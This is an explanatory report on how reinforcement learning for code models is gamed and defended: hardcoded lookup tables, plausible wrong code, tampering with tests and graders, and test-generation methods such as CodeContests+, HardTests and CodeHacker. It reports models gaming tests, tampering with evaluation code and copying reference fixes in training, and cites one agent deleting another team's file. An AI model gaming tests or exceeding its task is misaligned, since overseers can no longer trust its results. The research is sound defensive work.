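# Defences against test gaming in reinforcement learning for code: larger test suites, adversarial inputs and running-time checks

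## How tests become a training reward, and how models game them

In reinforcement learning, a model makes an attempt, a scoring procedure gives the attempt a number called the reward, and the training software adjusts the model to make attempts with high rewards more likely. For models that write code, the reward usually comes from software tests, which run the model's program on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected answers. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), because a program checks each answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning models this way. According to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, a correct attempt at a maths or coding problem earned 1 and any other attempt 0, and the company's researchers used test cases from programming competitions for code.

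A program can pass every test and still be wrong on other inputs, either because of an ordinary bug or because it contains little more than the expected answers. Test-suite gaming means earning the reward for passing tests without solving the task. It wastes training, and according to *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), cheating that a model learns on coding tasks can also spread to other misbehaviour.

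### The training loop

One round of training on a coding task runs as follows.

1. The training software picks a task, which consists of a written description and a set of tests.
2. The model in training, known as the policy, writes several programs for that task. Each attempt, from the prompt to the final program, is a rollout.
3. The grader, the software that runs the tests, executes each program in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment that limits what the program can reach. It stops any program that exceeds a time limit.
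4. A program that passes every test earns a reward of 1. A program that fails a test, crashes or runs out of time earns 0.
5. The training software changes the policy's internal weights to make the rewarded programs more likely, and moves on to the next task.

The grader can be as short as the one in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which is about twenty lines long. It writes the candidate program and the tests into the same temporary folder, runs them with a three-second limit, and returns 1 or 0. According to the comments in the code, it is a teaching skeleton, and a production system needs a hardened sandbox, resource limits, network isolation and a security review.

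Tasks from real software projects need more setup. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes a pipeline that starts from a change that fixed a reported problem in a project on the code-hosting site GitHub. The pipeline separates the fix from the tests that came with it, restores the project to its earlier, broken state, and adds a script that reports pass or fail. It accepts the script only if the broken project fails and the repaired project passes. The original fix, or gold patch, serves as the reference solution, a program that engineers trust to be correct. This is a fairly weak check because it uses only one wrong version of the code and one right one, and the Qwen Team acknowledges that it does not guarantee that the tests match the task description.

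A common rule for the update in step 5 is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO compares each rollout's reward with the average for its group, the rollouts that the policy produced for the same task; as *COPO* (2025) explains, programs above the average become more likely and programs below it less likely. The size of the push, called the advantage, is the reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation, in the form that *DAPO* (2025) gives:

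advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

*Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that if the programs in a group all pass or all fail, every advantage is zero and the rewards provide no training signal.

### A worked example

Suppose the task is to write a function that takes a non-empty list of integers and returns the largest sum of any non-empty run of consecutive elements. The policy can see three tests: [2, −1, 3] should give 4, [1, 2, 3] should give 6, and [−2, 5, −1] should give 5. It might write any of the following three programs.

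```
# Honest and correct
def largest_sum(xs):
    best = run = xs[0]
    for x in xs[1:]:
        run = max(x, run + x)
        best = max(best, run)
    return best

# Lookup table
def largest_sum(xs):
    answers = {(2, -1, 3): 4, (1, 2, 3): 6, (-2, 5, -1): 5}
    return answers.get(tuple(xs), 0)

# Plausible but wrong
def largest_sum(xs):
    best = run = 0
    for x in xs:
        run = max(0, run + x)
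        best = max(best, run)
    return best
```

All three pass. The last program closely resembles the correct one and differs mainly in its starting value. It fails when every number in the list is negative. For [−3, −1, −2], it returns 0 instead of −1.

The lookup table and the buggy program are both false positives, wrong programs that the tests accept. A false negative is a correct program that the tests reject. Suppose the task had asked for the stretch itself instead of its sum. In [3, −3, 3] the first number alone and the whole list both add up to 3, so a test that stored only one of these answers would fail a program that returned the other. The Qwen Team found real tests that required a typo from the original code as the expected output, which no sensible solution would reproduce.

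Two rates describe how well a grader separates correct programs from wrong ones. The true positive rate is the share of correct programs it accepts, and the true negative rate is the share of wrong programs it rejects. In a hypothetical group of eight rollouts for the list task, three programs are correct, one is a lookup table, two are copies of the buggy program and two crash. All three correct programs pass the three visible tests, so the true positive rate is 100%. Only two of the five wrong programs fail, so the true negative rate is 40%. Adding [−3, −1, −2] as a fourth test, hidden from the policy while it wrote, raises the true negative rate to 100% and changes which programs GRPO reinforces.

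| Program | Number in group | Advantage with three tests | Advantage with the fourth test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | 3 | +0.58 | +1.29 |
| Lookup table | 1 | +0.58 | −0.77 |
| Plausible but wrong | 2 | +0.58 | −0.77 |
| Crashes | 2 | −1.73 | −0.77 |

With three tests, training reinforces the lookup table just as strongly as the correct program. Adding a fourth test makes training discourage the lookup table and more than doubles how strongly it reinforces the correct program.

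A program that games the tests gets its largest advantage on hard tasks. If seven of the eight programs fail and the only one that passes is a lookup table, its advantage is +2.65, more than four times its advantage in the easier group. False negatives can have the same effect, because if the suite rejects every correct program, only a wrong one can be rewarded. Some training pipelines use the fraction of tests passed as the reward, as Zhang (2026) notes in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*. With that reward, the lookup table would still get 0.75 after the fourth test was added.

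Three tests is a realistic number, since MBPP, a widely used collection of short Python exercises, has an average of 3.1 per task by Zhang's count. An extended version, MBPP+, has 105.4. Zhang also explains that an average error rate can mislead because a weak test suite accepts the same wrong program every time the policy writes it. The error never averages out, and training keeps rewarding that program. Several studies have instead modelled grader mistakes as random flips of the pass or fail signal, drawn afresh at each attempt, and Plesner and colleagues found that up to 15% of such noise does little harm to training. Two graders with the same true negative rate could therefore do quite different amounts of damage, depending on whether their mistakes are random or fall repeatedly on the same programs.

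### Three kinds of unearned reward

A program can game its tests without looking like deliberate cheating. In a November 2025 piece on AI models that cheat on evaluations, the US standards institute NIST judges cheating by whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood. The same approach suits training, because the update rule responds only to the reward. However, how a program passed the tests matters a good deal when choosing a defence.

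**Hardcoding** means writing a program that recognises test inputs and returns stored answers, as the lookup table does. The Qwen Team automatically reviewed a Qwen-Turbo model's rollouts on its training tasks and flagged "visible-test overfitting" in 30.00% of them. A flag marks suspicious behaviour but does not prove a hack. Flagged rollouts passed less often than the model's rollouts overall (51.62% against 59.99%), perhaps because the policy relies on the visible tests when it cannot find a real solution. Better tests can defeat hardcoding, but only if the policy cannot read them, since it could handle a fourth visible test by adding a fourth row to the table.

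The program with the bad starting value is an example of **honest-looking wrong code**. Zhang calls such programs natural false positives and stresses that they look like sincere attempts, with no sign of cheating in their structure. A reviewer who searches for stored answers will find none. An input on which the program fails will expose it, so better tests help most directly here, whether or not the policy can see them.

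**Tampering with the grader** means interfering with how the reward is decided instead of solving the task, for instance by altering the tests or the scoring code. NIST cites cases that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, observed while testing software and AI research skills. In the Qwen Team's review, 3.69% of rollouts showed signs of tampering with the tests' expected results and 8.25% with the surrounding evaluation software. Better tests do not prevent this, because a program that can change the reported result can appear to pass any test suite. The remedy is to isolate the grader so that the program cannot access its files or change its result.

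Researchers sometimes define these categories differently. The Qwen Team treats all reward hacking as a special case of false positives, but one behaviour on its list does not fit that definition well. In 4.32% of rollouts the policy retrieved material from the existing solution, and those rollouts passed 72.34% of the time, well above the overall figure. A policy that copies the published fix submits a correct program, so no test could reject it without also rejecting an honest solution. Only monitoring the rollout would reveal the copying.

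In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) built an environment where agents could easily hardcode answers or edit the test files, then compared three ways of catching them: held-out tests, a language model judge, and a check for edits to the test files. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, while held-out tests brought only minimal improvement. This suggests that held-out tests alone are a poor way to measure how much gaming occurs. They may still be useful in training, where a solution that fails them can be denied the reward.

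### How common cheating is, and the defences against it

Released models differ widely in how often they cheat. The most recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It reports how often agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools) cheated to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. At the high end, Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

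Gray Swan measures finished agents on test scenarios, not policies in the middle of training, so a low score does not show that the developer's training tests were sound. Those tests may have rewarded many wrong programs without producing an agent that cheats in Gray Swan's scenarios. Cheating here also covers much more than test-suite gaming. In one example that Faisal describes, an agent told to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using. The scores also have wide confidence intervals, such as 1.2% to 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 4.1%. Uncertainty of that size is far too small to explain a gap between 0.8% and 62.8%, but the order of models with similar scores may not mean much.

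Each practical defence targets a particular weakness in the training loop. Large, varied test suites are meant to catch wrong code that looks like a genuine attempt and passes a handful of examples. Adversarial inputs are valid inputs chosen to make a particular wrong or slow program fail, and they target bugs so narrow that even a large general suite may miss them. Hidden, freshly generated or altered tests use inputs that a lookup table was not built to recognise. Where the policy can see the tests anyway, reward rules that penalise hardcoding are meant to remove the incentive for it. Running-time checks target slow positives, which are programs that return right answers and pass the tests but are too slow for the task's stated limits. A suite of small inputs will rarely expose them.

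## Building large and varied test suites

A test suite checks a program on a sample of the inputs it might receive. Suppose a wrong program fails on a fraction p of valid inputs, and the grader runs it on n inputs drawn independently at random. Each input misses the bug with probability 1 − p, so all n of them miss it with probability (1 − p)^n:

chance of catching the program = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a program fails on one input in 1,000, then 100 random tests catch the bug about 10% of the time and 3,000 catch it about 95% of the time. Reaching 95% takes roughly 3/p tests, where p is the fraction of inputs that fail, so a bug ten times rarer needs ten times as many tests. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) points out that formal verification avoids this sampling problem because it proves a program correct on every input. However, a proof usually needs more than the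 code and a specification, and supplying the rest is the bottleneck.

A 5% chance of missing a bug might be acceptable when checking a single program. In training, the policy writes many programs for the same task, and the chance that the suite misses at least one bug grows with each wrong program. If 14 different wrong programs each fail on one input in 1,000, and their failures are unrelated, at least one of them will more likely than not pass all 3,000 tests. A policy that writes eight programs each time it is given the task could produce that many wrong ones by the second time.

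Testing also changes which bugs remain. Suppose 900 wrong programs each fail on half of all inputs, and another 100 each fail on one input in 1,000. A suite of 100 random tests removes essentially all of the first group and leaves about 90 of the second. The wrong programs that still earn a reward all have rare bugs, and training pushes the policy towards writing more programs like them.

The formula is too optimistic for a suite full of similar tests. The chance of catching a bug depends on how often the program fails on the kind of input the suite contains, which can be far below p. The buggy largest-sum program from the earlier example fails only when every number in the list is negative, so a single list of negative numbers is enough to catch it. But if each test is a random list of 20 numbers, each equally likely to be positive or negative, only about one list in a million triggers the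 bug, and a suite of 3,000 such lists has about a 0.3% chance of catching it.

### Four ways to make tests

People wrote the earliest suites by hand. Handwritten tests can be very good, but they are expensive, and a short suite misses any corner case its writer did not think of. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) estimated that 30% of the programs that passed the tests in HumanEval, a set of short Python problems with an average of fewer than eight tests each, were wrong. Programming contests have much stronger handwritten suites, but most of these are private. Codeforces, one of the largest contest sites, truncates tests longer than about 400 characters, so a dataset collected from the site lacks the large inputs.

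Experts also make mistakes when they write tests. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) mentions a problem at the 2007 world finals of the main university programming contest that had an invalid test. It also gives an input, built by the researchers, for which a program that passes the official Codeforces tests prints 2 instead of the right answer, 3.

**Mutation** makes new inputs by altering existing ones. For AlphaCode, a system that wrote contest programs, Li and colleagues flipped bits, increased or decreased integers, and swapped or changed characters in strings. They kept a new input only if 30 correct solutions all gave the same output on it, and stopped at 200 new tests or ten hours of processor time per problem. EvalPlus (2023) applied mutation to HumanEval and MBPP, expanding MBPP into the much larger MBPP+. A language model that has seen the reference solution proposes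 some starting inputs, and a mutation step that accounts for data types recombines them into many more.

Mutated inputs resemble the ones they came from, so mutating small inputs produces more small inputs and misses corner cases with a different structure. Mutation also ignores the task's constraints. If the input has to be a network of one-way links with no loops, changing one number can create a loop. Requiring 30 solutions to give the same output filters out some of these invalid inputs but not all, because the solutions can also give the same output for an invalid input.

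**Direct writing by a language model** handles constraints better, because the model can read them in the task description. TACO, a training set of about 25,000 problems, has tests of this kind. But a model cannot write out very large inputs, such as a graph with a million points, and longer inputs are more likely to contain mistakes. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from AceCoder, a pipeline in which a model writes the inputs and expected outputs together. One task was to find the most expensive meal on a menu with up to 100,000 main dishes and 100,000 side dishes, but none of its sixteen tests had more than five of either. Such tests cannot catch a program that gives wrong answers or becomes too slow only on large inputs. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) found the same weakness across fifteen models. GPT-4.1's tests,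 for instance, scored 42.0 against programs that gave wrong answers but only 20.9 against programs that exceeded the time limit.

**Generator programs** remove the limit on input size. The model writes a short program that prints the input, and this program can produce a list of 100,000 numbers as easily as a list of ten. But random inputs tend to be typical. He and colleagues describe a task on trees (branching structures) where a naive solution slows down only if the tree is very deep. Random trees are shallow, so the naive solution passes unless the generator is written to build a long chain. Generators therefore miss bugs that appear only on inputs with a special structure they weren't written to produce. And if the model leaves a constraint out of a generator, every test it produces may break that constraint.

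### What later audits found in AlphaCode's tests

AlphaCode's tests are the best-known early attempt at a large suite. To estimate the false positive rate, Li and colleagues took 50 problems that one of their models had solved and checked one accepted program for each by hand. With the original tests, about 12 per problem, 62% of the accepted programs were wrong. Adding generated tests and dropping problems that still had too few cut this to 4%. The resulting dataset, CodeContests, became a common source of training tasks.

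The 4% figure is based on two programs out of 50, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 14%. It comes from the evaluation problems, which had an average of 190 generated tests each. The training problems averaged 79, and Li and colleagues did not filter out those with thin test coverage. The figure also excludes programs that were correct but too slow, and 46% of the accepted programs were either wrong or too slow.

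Wang and colleagues later had a language model write validators, programs that check whether an input obeys the problem's constraints, and ran them on all 1.18 million generated tests in CodeContests. Only 67.1% of the tests passed. Many problems with several correct answers also had no checker, so the grader rejected any answer other than the stored one. For more than 4,000 problems, the suites accepted at most a tenth of the programs known to be correct.

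The 2022 estimate could not have revealed this because it measured only how many accepted programs were wrong. It also used only problems that a model had solved, which excluded any problem whose tests reject every program.

### CodeContests+

Wang and colleagues, most of them at ByteDance, replaced all of these tests. They first removed unusable problems, leaving 11,690 of the original 13,610, and then ran the following pipeline on each.

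1. A language model agent reads the task description, lists the constraints on the input and works out which mistakes contestants are likely to make. It then writes a generator whose command-line options control the size and shape of the input, along with about 20 commands for running it. For a task about a garden laid out as a grid, the options included putting the important squares in the corners, in a line or in a block.
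2. A second agent writes a validator, which reports the constraint that an input breaks and, where possible, the line. The pipeline tries the validator on the sample inputs in the task description. If it rejects them, the agent has to fix it.
3. The validator checks every generated input. Any failures go back to the first agent with the reasons, and it revises the generator and commands until all the inputs pass.
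4. The reference solution runs on each valid input, and the pipeline stores its output as the expected answer.
5. A third agent provides a checker, which decides whether a program's output is acceptable. About a quarter of Codeforces problems have more than one valid answer, sometimes far too many to list, so the checker has to test the answer's properties. For other problems the agent picks a ready-made checker, such as one that tolerates small rounding errors.
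6. The pipeline makes further tests by rerunning the same commands with new random seeds. It computes the seed from the text of the command, so the same command gives the same test on any machine, and adding a meaningless label to the command gives a new one. One run of each command yields an average of 25 tests per problem, and five runs yield 98.

Two kinds of error remain. If the second agent overlooks a constraint, the validator will accept inputs that break it, and Wang and colleagues found no automatic way to detect this. Checkers for tasks with several valid answers are also hard to write, and when they are wrong, it is usually because they reject a correct answer.

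Wang and colleagues evaluated the new suites using 1.72 million contestants' submissions already labelled correct or incorrect, with up to 100 of each for each of 10,166 problems. They ran these programs on both the new and the original suites and counted the problems for which the true positive and true negative rates both exceeded a threshold. With the new suites of 98 tests, almost twice as many problems met this criterion as with the original suites. With only 25 tests, a quarter as many as in the original suites, over 80% more problems met it.

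These figures imply that quadrupling the tests by changing the seeds increased the number of usable problems by only about a tenth. Most of the gain came from having valid tests and proper checkers. This fits the point about near-duplicates, since a new seed produces tests with different numbers but the same structure as existing ones.

For the training experiment, Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned the open model Qwen2.5-32B on examples of reasoning. They then trained one copy with the old tests and one with the new, giving a reward of +1 for passing every test and −1 otherwise. The scores below are the share of problems solved in one attempt, averaged over 15 attempts, on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent contest problems.

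| Tests used in training | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 95.8% | 78.6% | 32.9% |
| CodeContests+ | 96.5% | 81.2% | 34.0% |

The new tests did slightly better at every level. The comparison also favours them, because the training set contained only problems on which the new suites had scored at least 90% for both rates. Many of the original suites were so bad that a larger gap would not have been surprising.

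### HardTests

He and colleagues built HardTests, a set of 26,600 contest problems, with GPT-4o writing the tests. Their pipeline also uses a validator and, for the 25.4% of problems that need one, a special checker. It differs mainly in mixing several kinds of input, so that each kind covers bugs that the others miss:

- The model writes ten small inputs directly, in the style of the examples in the task description.
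- A generator produces 20 random inputs within the stated ranges.
- Where the answer falls into categories, such as yes or no, a separate generator for each category replaces the general one and produces ten inputs. Without this, nearly every random input might have the answer "no", and a program that always printed "no" would pass.
- The model describes several flawed solutions, thinks of situations in which they would fail, and writes a generator for each situation, which runs ten times.

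In one example in the prompt for the last kind, the task is to decide whether a whole number from 1 to 100 is the sum of two positive even numbers. A program that outputs "yes" for every even number is wrong only for 2. Twenty random numbers would include 2 about 18% of the time, while a generator written to catch this mistake always includes it.

To test the suites, He and colleagues had three language models write programs for 1,253 problems and compared each suite's verdicts with the official judges' verdicts. They report precision, the share of accepted programs that are correct. Programs that are too slow count as wrong. The table gives the results for the weakest model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B.

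| Tests | Difficulty 1 | Difficulty 2 | Difficulty 3 | Difficulty 4+ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACO | 96.4% | 76.0% | 53.8% | 17.8% | 61.0% |
| CodeContests | 92.6% | 63.9% | 39.3% | 10.8% | 51.6% |
| HardTests, directly written inputs only | 88.3% | 44.4% | 29.0% | 8.0% | 42.4% |
| HardTests without the inputs aimed at flawed solutions | 95.0% | 53.2% | 62.8% | 47.7% | 64.7% |
| HardTests, all inputs | 95.2% | 95.0% | 70.8% | 55.9% | 79.2% |

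Precision, the share of accepted programs that are correct, falls with difficulty partly because a weak model writes few correct programs for hard problems. A suite that accepts every correct program and rejects 90% of wrong ones has a precision of 91% when half of the programs are correct, but only 34% when 5% are. A suite that works well on easy problems can therefore reward mostly wrong programs on hard problems, where a policy has the most to learn.

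On programs written by people, HardTests had an average precision of 79.1%, slightly below TACO's 81.5%, although it accepted 93% of the correct programs and TACO only 81%. He and colleagues think HardTests compares better with TACO on programs written by language models because models more often write code that is correct but slow. HardTests has the larger inputs that expose such code. Exceeding the time limit accounted for 30.0% of the models' failures and 14.9% of people's.

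He and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, twice on about 5,000 problems that appear in both datasets, changing only the tests between runs. They measured pass@1, the share of benchmark problems solved in a single attempt, and pass@10, the share solved at least once in ten attempts.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-4B | 38.5% | 56.2% |
| Trained with TACO's tests | 37.0% | 57.1% |
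| Trained with HardTests | 39.4% | 64.8% |

Training with the weaker tests left pass@1 lower than no training at all. *HardTestGen*, a later poster by the same group (He, Choi and colleagues, 2026), concludes that "bad rewards are worse than no RL". This result is weak support for such a strong claim, because the benchmark had only 105 problems and the drop is equivalent to fewer than two of them. The gain of 8.6 points in pass@10, or about nine problems, is better evidence that the tests made a difference.

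In a more recent comparison, elaborate methods of making tests did no better than a simpler one. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, trained the larger Qwen3-32B on about 3,300 problems with suites made in different ways, each capped at about 40 tests per problem. The model scored 65.3% on LiveCodeBench after training with tests made by the HardTests method, 65.4% with CodeContests+, and 65.8% with tests that a language model wrote directly and then corrected against the reference solution.

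Zhang and colleagues' own suite, RobustTests, reached 67.8% with the same pass-or-fail reward. The exact ranking deserves some scepticism because they were comparing their method with rivals and had to reimplement HardTests to do so. The cap also removed much of what the larger versions of CodeContests+ offer. Still, higher precision on a fixed set of programs does not seem to guarantee a better policy.

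### What large suites cost

Every added test might be invalid and reject correct programs. If each test is invalid with probability e, a suite of n tests is sound with probability (1 − e)^n. With one invalid test in 1,000, a suite of 100 tests is sound about 90% of the time. A suite of 3,000, which was large enough to catch the rare bug, is sound only about 5% of the time, so it would nearly always reject correct programs.

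Current pipelines produce far more than one bad test in 1,000. In RobustTests, validators rejected about 30% of the roughly 200 raw tests per problem, and manual inspection found that about 10% of the accepted tests were still invalid. If the invalid tests were spread evenly, hardly any suite of 40 tests would be free of them. Training worked anyway, so the invalid tests are probably concentrated in certain problems, or many of them do no harm.

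Zhang and colleagues reduce the harm from invalid tests by giving a small reward for partial success. A program that passes some of the tests receives up to 0.1, in proportion to the share it passes, while a program that passes all of them receives 1.1. A correct program that fails one invalid test therefore still scores above most wrong ones. The partial reward should be small because a lookup table can earn it too. Adding this reward raised the LiveCodeBench score from 67.8% to 68.4%. It helped about twice as much when Zhang and colleagues switched off the validators and let more invalid tests in.

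Reference solutions can also be wrong. If a reference solution mishandles a corner case, the suite rejects programs that handle it properly and accepts programs that make the same mistake. He et al. abandoned 6.6% of the problems they tried because every supposedly correct solution they had collected was faulty. For the rest, they ran up to eight human-written solutions and required two of them to agree on more than 90% of the inputs. However, the inputs on which trusted solutions disagree may be the hardest ones, so discarding them can remove some of the most useful tests.

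Making the tests is cheap. HardTests cost an average of $0.23 per problem in GPT-4o fees, or about $6,000 for the whole dataset. Running them takes more computation, because the grader has to run them on every rollout. He et al. report 5.1 seconds of processor time per program, with an average of 39 tests per problem and testing stopped at the first failure. They call this negligible compared with the time spent generating programs and updating the model's weights. Wang et al., by contrast, say grading takes about as much computation as the weight updates. Their experiment with 1.72 million programs needed more than 300 million runs on a cluster of 25,000 processor cores.

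Both descriptions can be right, depending on the size of the suite. At 5.1 seconds each, 2,000 rollouts take just under three hours of processor time, which 100 cores finish in less than two minutes. If the time grew in proportion to the number of tests, a suite of 3,000 would take the same 100 cores over two hours at every training step. This is a rough upper estimate because many wrong programs would fail early, but it explains why training suites usually have tens of tests instead of thousands.

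### Keeping the power with fewer tests

*How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to calculate the minimum number of tests needed. It uses a table with one row for each known wrong program and one column for each test, with a 1 where the program fails the test and a 0 where it passes. Two tests with identical columns catch the same programs, so one of them is redundant.

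In linear algebra, the rank of a table is the size of the largest set of columns in which none can be built by adding and subtracting multiples of the others. Every column outside such a set can be built this way from the columns in it. A program that passes all the tests in the set has only zeros in those columns, so it has zeros everywhere and passes the entire suite. Those tests therefore catch every program in the table that the full suite catches. In the benchmark that Luo and colleagues built from contest submissions, the rank averages about 11 per problem.

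The table also shows that wrong programs often repeat the same mistakes. After filtering, Luo and colleagues needed less than 2% of the original submissions to represent the distinct error patterns. When they scored test-writing methods on this reduced set, where a common mistake no longer counts hundreds of times, the best combination of method and model caught only about 60% of the wrong programs. A high true negative rate on ordinary submissions may therefore come mostly from catching easy, common bugs.

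*EvolveCoder* (Ruan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to training. It collects 64 programs per problem from eight open models and runs them all on a growing pool of tests. It then groups tests that exactly the same programs pass, and keeps at most five from each group. After three rounds of adding and removing tests, the average suite had grown from 11 tests to 35, and the share of sampled programs that passed had fallen from 43.8% to 31.2%. Training Qwen3-4B with the resulting suites raised its average score on four coding benchmarks by 4.2 points.

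Ruan and colleagues also delete any test that fewer than 10% of the programs pass, reasoning that it is probably wrong. This is sensible when a language model wrote most of the tests, but it would also remove valid tests for very rare corner cases. They acknowledge that a falling pass rate does not by itself show that the tests have improved, since invalid tests would lower it too.

RobustTests provides the clearest evidence that selection itself helps. Zhang and colleagues group tests with similar patterns of passes and failures, then take tests from each group in turn until they have about 40. Applying this to the existing CodeContests+ tests, without adding new ones, raised the trained model's score from 65.4% to 66.9%. The number of tests stayed the same, so the gain came from choosing more varied ones.

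Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeContests-O*, reached a similar result by showing a language model which wrong programs had passed and which correct ones had failed, then letting it revise the test generator. Across about 11 million submissions, their suites of about 40 tests accepted 89.4% of correct programs and rejected 90.9% of wrong ones. These suites did better than the original CodeContests and CodeContests+, whose largest version has about 97 tests per problem by the paper's count.

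A test suite with more repetition can lose more of its tests without becoming much less precise. He et al. removed a random 60% of the official tests for 500 problems from the contest site AtCoder, and precision fell by only 0.6 points. The same cut to HardTests lowered precision by 5.9 points, which suggests that its tests were less repetitive.

All of these methods choose tests by how well the tests separate programs already collected. The guarantee from the rank of the table covers only those programs, so a test that looks redundant may be the only one that catches a mistake the policy starts making later in training. Ruan and colleagues reduce this risk by sampling from eight different models, but training can still lead a policy to a bug that none of the eight produced.

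## Adversarial tests aimed at particular wrong programs

Instead of choosing tests from a general pool, a developer can start from a wrong program and work out which input breaks it.

Long random lists almost never expose the bug in the largest-sum program, but anyone who reads the code can see that `best` starts at 0 and never decreases, so the program cannot return a negative number. A single list of only negative numbers is therefore enough to make it fail. Reading the code helps most with bugs that random sampling rarely finds. But someone has to understand the program, and has to start again for each new kind of bug.

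Some programming contests on Codeforces include a hacking phase, in which a contestant can submit an input meant to break someone else's program. If it works, the attacker gains points and the program's author may lose some. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out in *CodeHacker* that finding such an input is often no easier than solving the original problem.

### CodeHacker

Shi and colleagues built an agent that automatically hacks contest programs by finding inputs that make them fail. A hack is invalid if the input breaks the task's rules or the checker misjudges the output, so the agent first attacks its own tools to find such errors.

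1. **Calibrate the validator.** A language model writes a validator and then tries to fool it, using an invalid input that it should reject and an unusual but valid one that it should accept. Each mistake goes into the prompt for the next version. This continues until several attacks in a row have failed.
2. **Calibrate the checker.** The model attacks the checker with a wrong output that looks right and a correct output in an unexpected form. The model might itself be mistaken about which outputs are correct, so it uses tiny inputs and shows its working, and a second model reviews the result. People had to step in for fewer than 5% of cases.
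3. **Analyse the target.** The agent reads the program, guesses at a weakness and tests the guess by running the program on small inputs or doing calculations in Python. Suppose the program stores the number of ways to choose N items from 2N in a 64-bit integer. A short calculation shows that the number no longer fits once N reaches 34.
4. **Generate inputs.** A stress generator produces very large inputs and extreme structures, such as long, thin trees. A second generator follows the plan from step 3, with the model writing a program that prints the input. A third, described below, attacks programs that use hashing.
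5. **Judge the attack.** A hack succeeds only if the validator accepts the input, the reference solution passes on it, and the target program fails. Failure can mean a wrong answer, a crash, or running out of time or memory.

The calibration steps found mistakes in CodeContests+. One validator rejected memory blocks of the smallest legal size. Another allowed about two million friendships in a task that limited them to 100,000, which could make a correct program time out.

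The hashing attack is a good example of an input that sampling would almost never find. Some programs compare long strings by computing a short number, or hash, for each and checking whether the numbers match. A common hash of a string with letters a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on is

h(a) = (a₀ + a₁q + a₂q² + …) mod p

where q and p are constants written in the program. Two different strings, a and b, have the same hash if the differences between their letters, dⱼ = aⱼ − bⱼ, satisfy

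d₀ + d₁q + d₂q² + … ≡ 0 (mod p)

Each difference must lie between −25 and 25 so that both strings use only lower-case letters. Once the agent has read q and p in the code, it can find suitable differences with lattice reduction, a method for finding short vectors that satisfy such equations. If the number of possible hash values, M, is fairly small, the agent can instead generate random strings until two have the same hash. An even chance of success takes about 1.18√M strings, or roughly 75,000 for a 32-bit hash. The generator broke all the hashes of this type, though only about 0.4% of the submissions used them.

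Shi and colleagues measured the effect on 2,000 problems from CodeContests+, half of which needed a special checker.

| Tests | Standard checker: true positive rate | Standard checker: true negative rate | Special checker: true positive rate | Special checker: true negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests+ | 96.0% | 85.7% | 96.6% | 84.0% |
| With hack inputs added | 95.9% | 96.3% | 96.4% | 96.1% |

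The hack inputs caught about three-quarters of the wrong programs that had still been passing, and the true positive rate barely changed. Calibrating the tools contributed little. On problems with special checkers, it raised the true negative rate from 82.2% to 84.0%, and the hack inputs accounted for the rest of the increase.

However, the agent chose its targets from programs that passed the CodeContests+ tests but failed the official ones, and the same programs count towards the true negative rate. The table therefore shows that the attacks worked on their targets, but it is much weaker evidence about wrong programs that nobody has attacked.

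The hack success rate, the share of target programs that the agent broke, was 64.8% with DeepSeek V3.2, 51.4% with GPT-5-Mini and 35.7% with Gemini 3.0 Flash. Switching off DeepSeek V3.2's reasoning mode lowered its rate to 23.8%. With GPT-5-Mini, removing the analysis step lowered the rate to 49.9%, and removing the loop that lets the agent correct a failed attack lowered it to 46.6%, so trial and error seems to matter at least as much as a good initial diagnosis.

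Shi and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B once with the CodeContests+ tests and once with the hack inputs added to those tests. They measured the pass@1 of both models on 287 LiveCodeBench problems from AtCoder, a different contest site from the one that supplied the training problems.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-4B | 91.0% | 63.2% | 11.8% |
| Trained with CodeContests+ | 94.0% | 58.8% | 15.1% |
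| Trained with hack inputs added | 94.0% | 66.2% | 17.1% |

These percentages correspond to 122, 126 and 134 problems solved. The hack inputs added eight solved problems out of 287, which is encouraging, but the difference could easily change if the training were repeated.

### AutoCode

Attacking programs one at a time is slow. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *AutoCode*, aimed at common types of mistake instead, without reading any particular program. Their system has three generators:

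- **Exhaustive small cases.** The first generator tries every combination of small values, which covers the simplest corner cases completely.
- **Random extremes.** The second produces large random inputs that push numbers to their limits, along with inputs known to defeat common shortcuts.
- **Timeout cases.** The third builds structures that force an inefficient method to do as much work as possible.

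A validator then removes invalid inputs. The system chooses this validator from three candidates by testing them on 40 inputs. Of these, 30 are almost valid, since such inputs are the easiest to accept by mistake.

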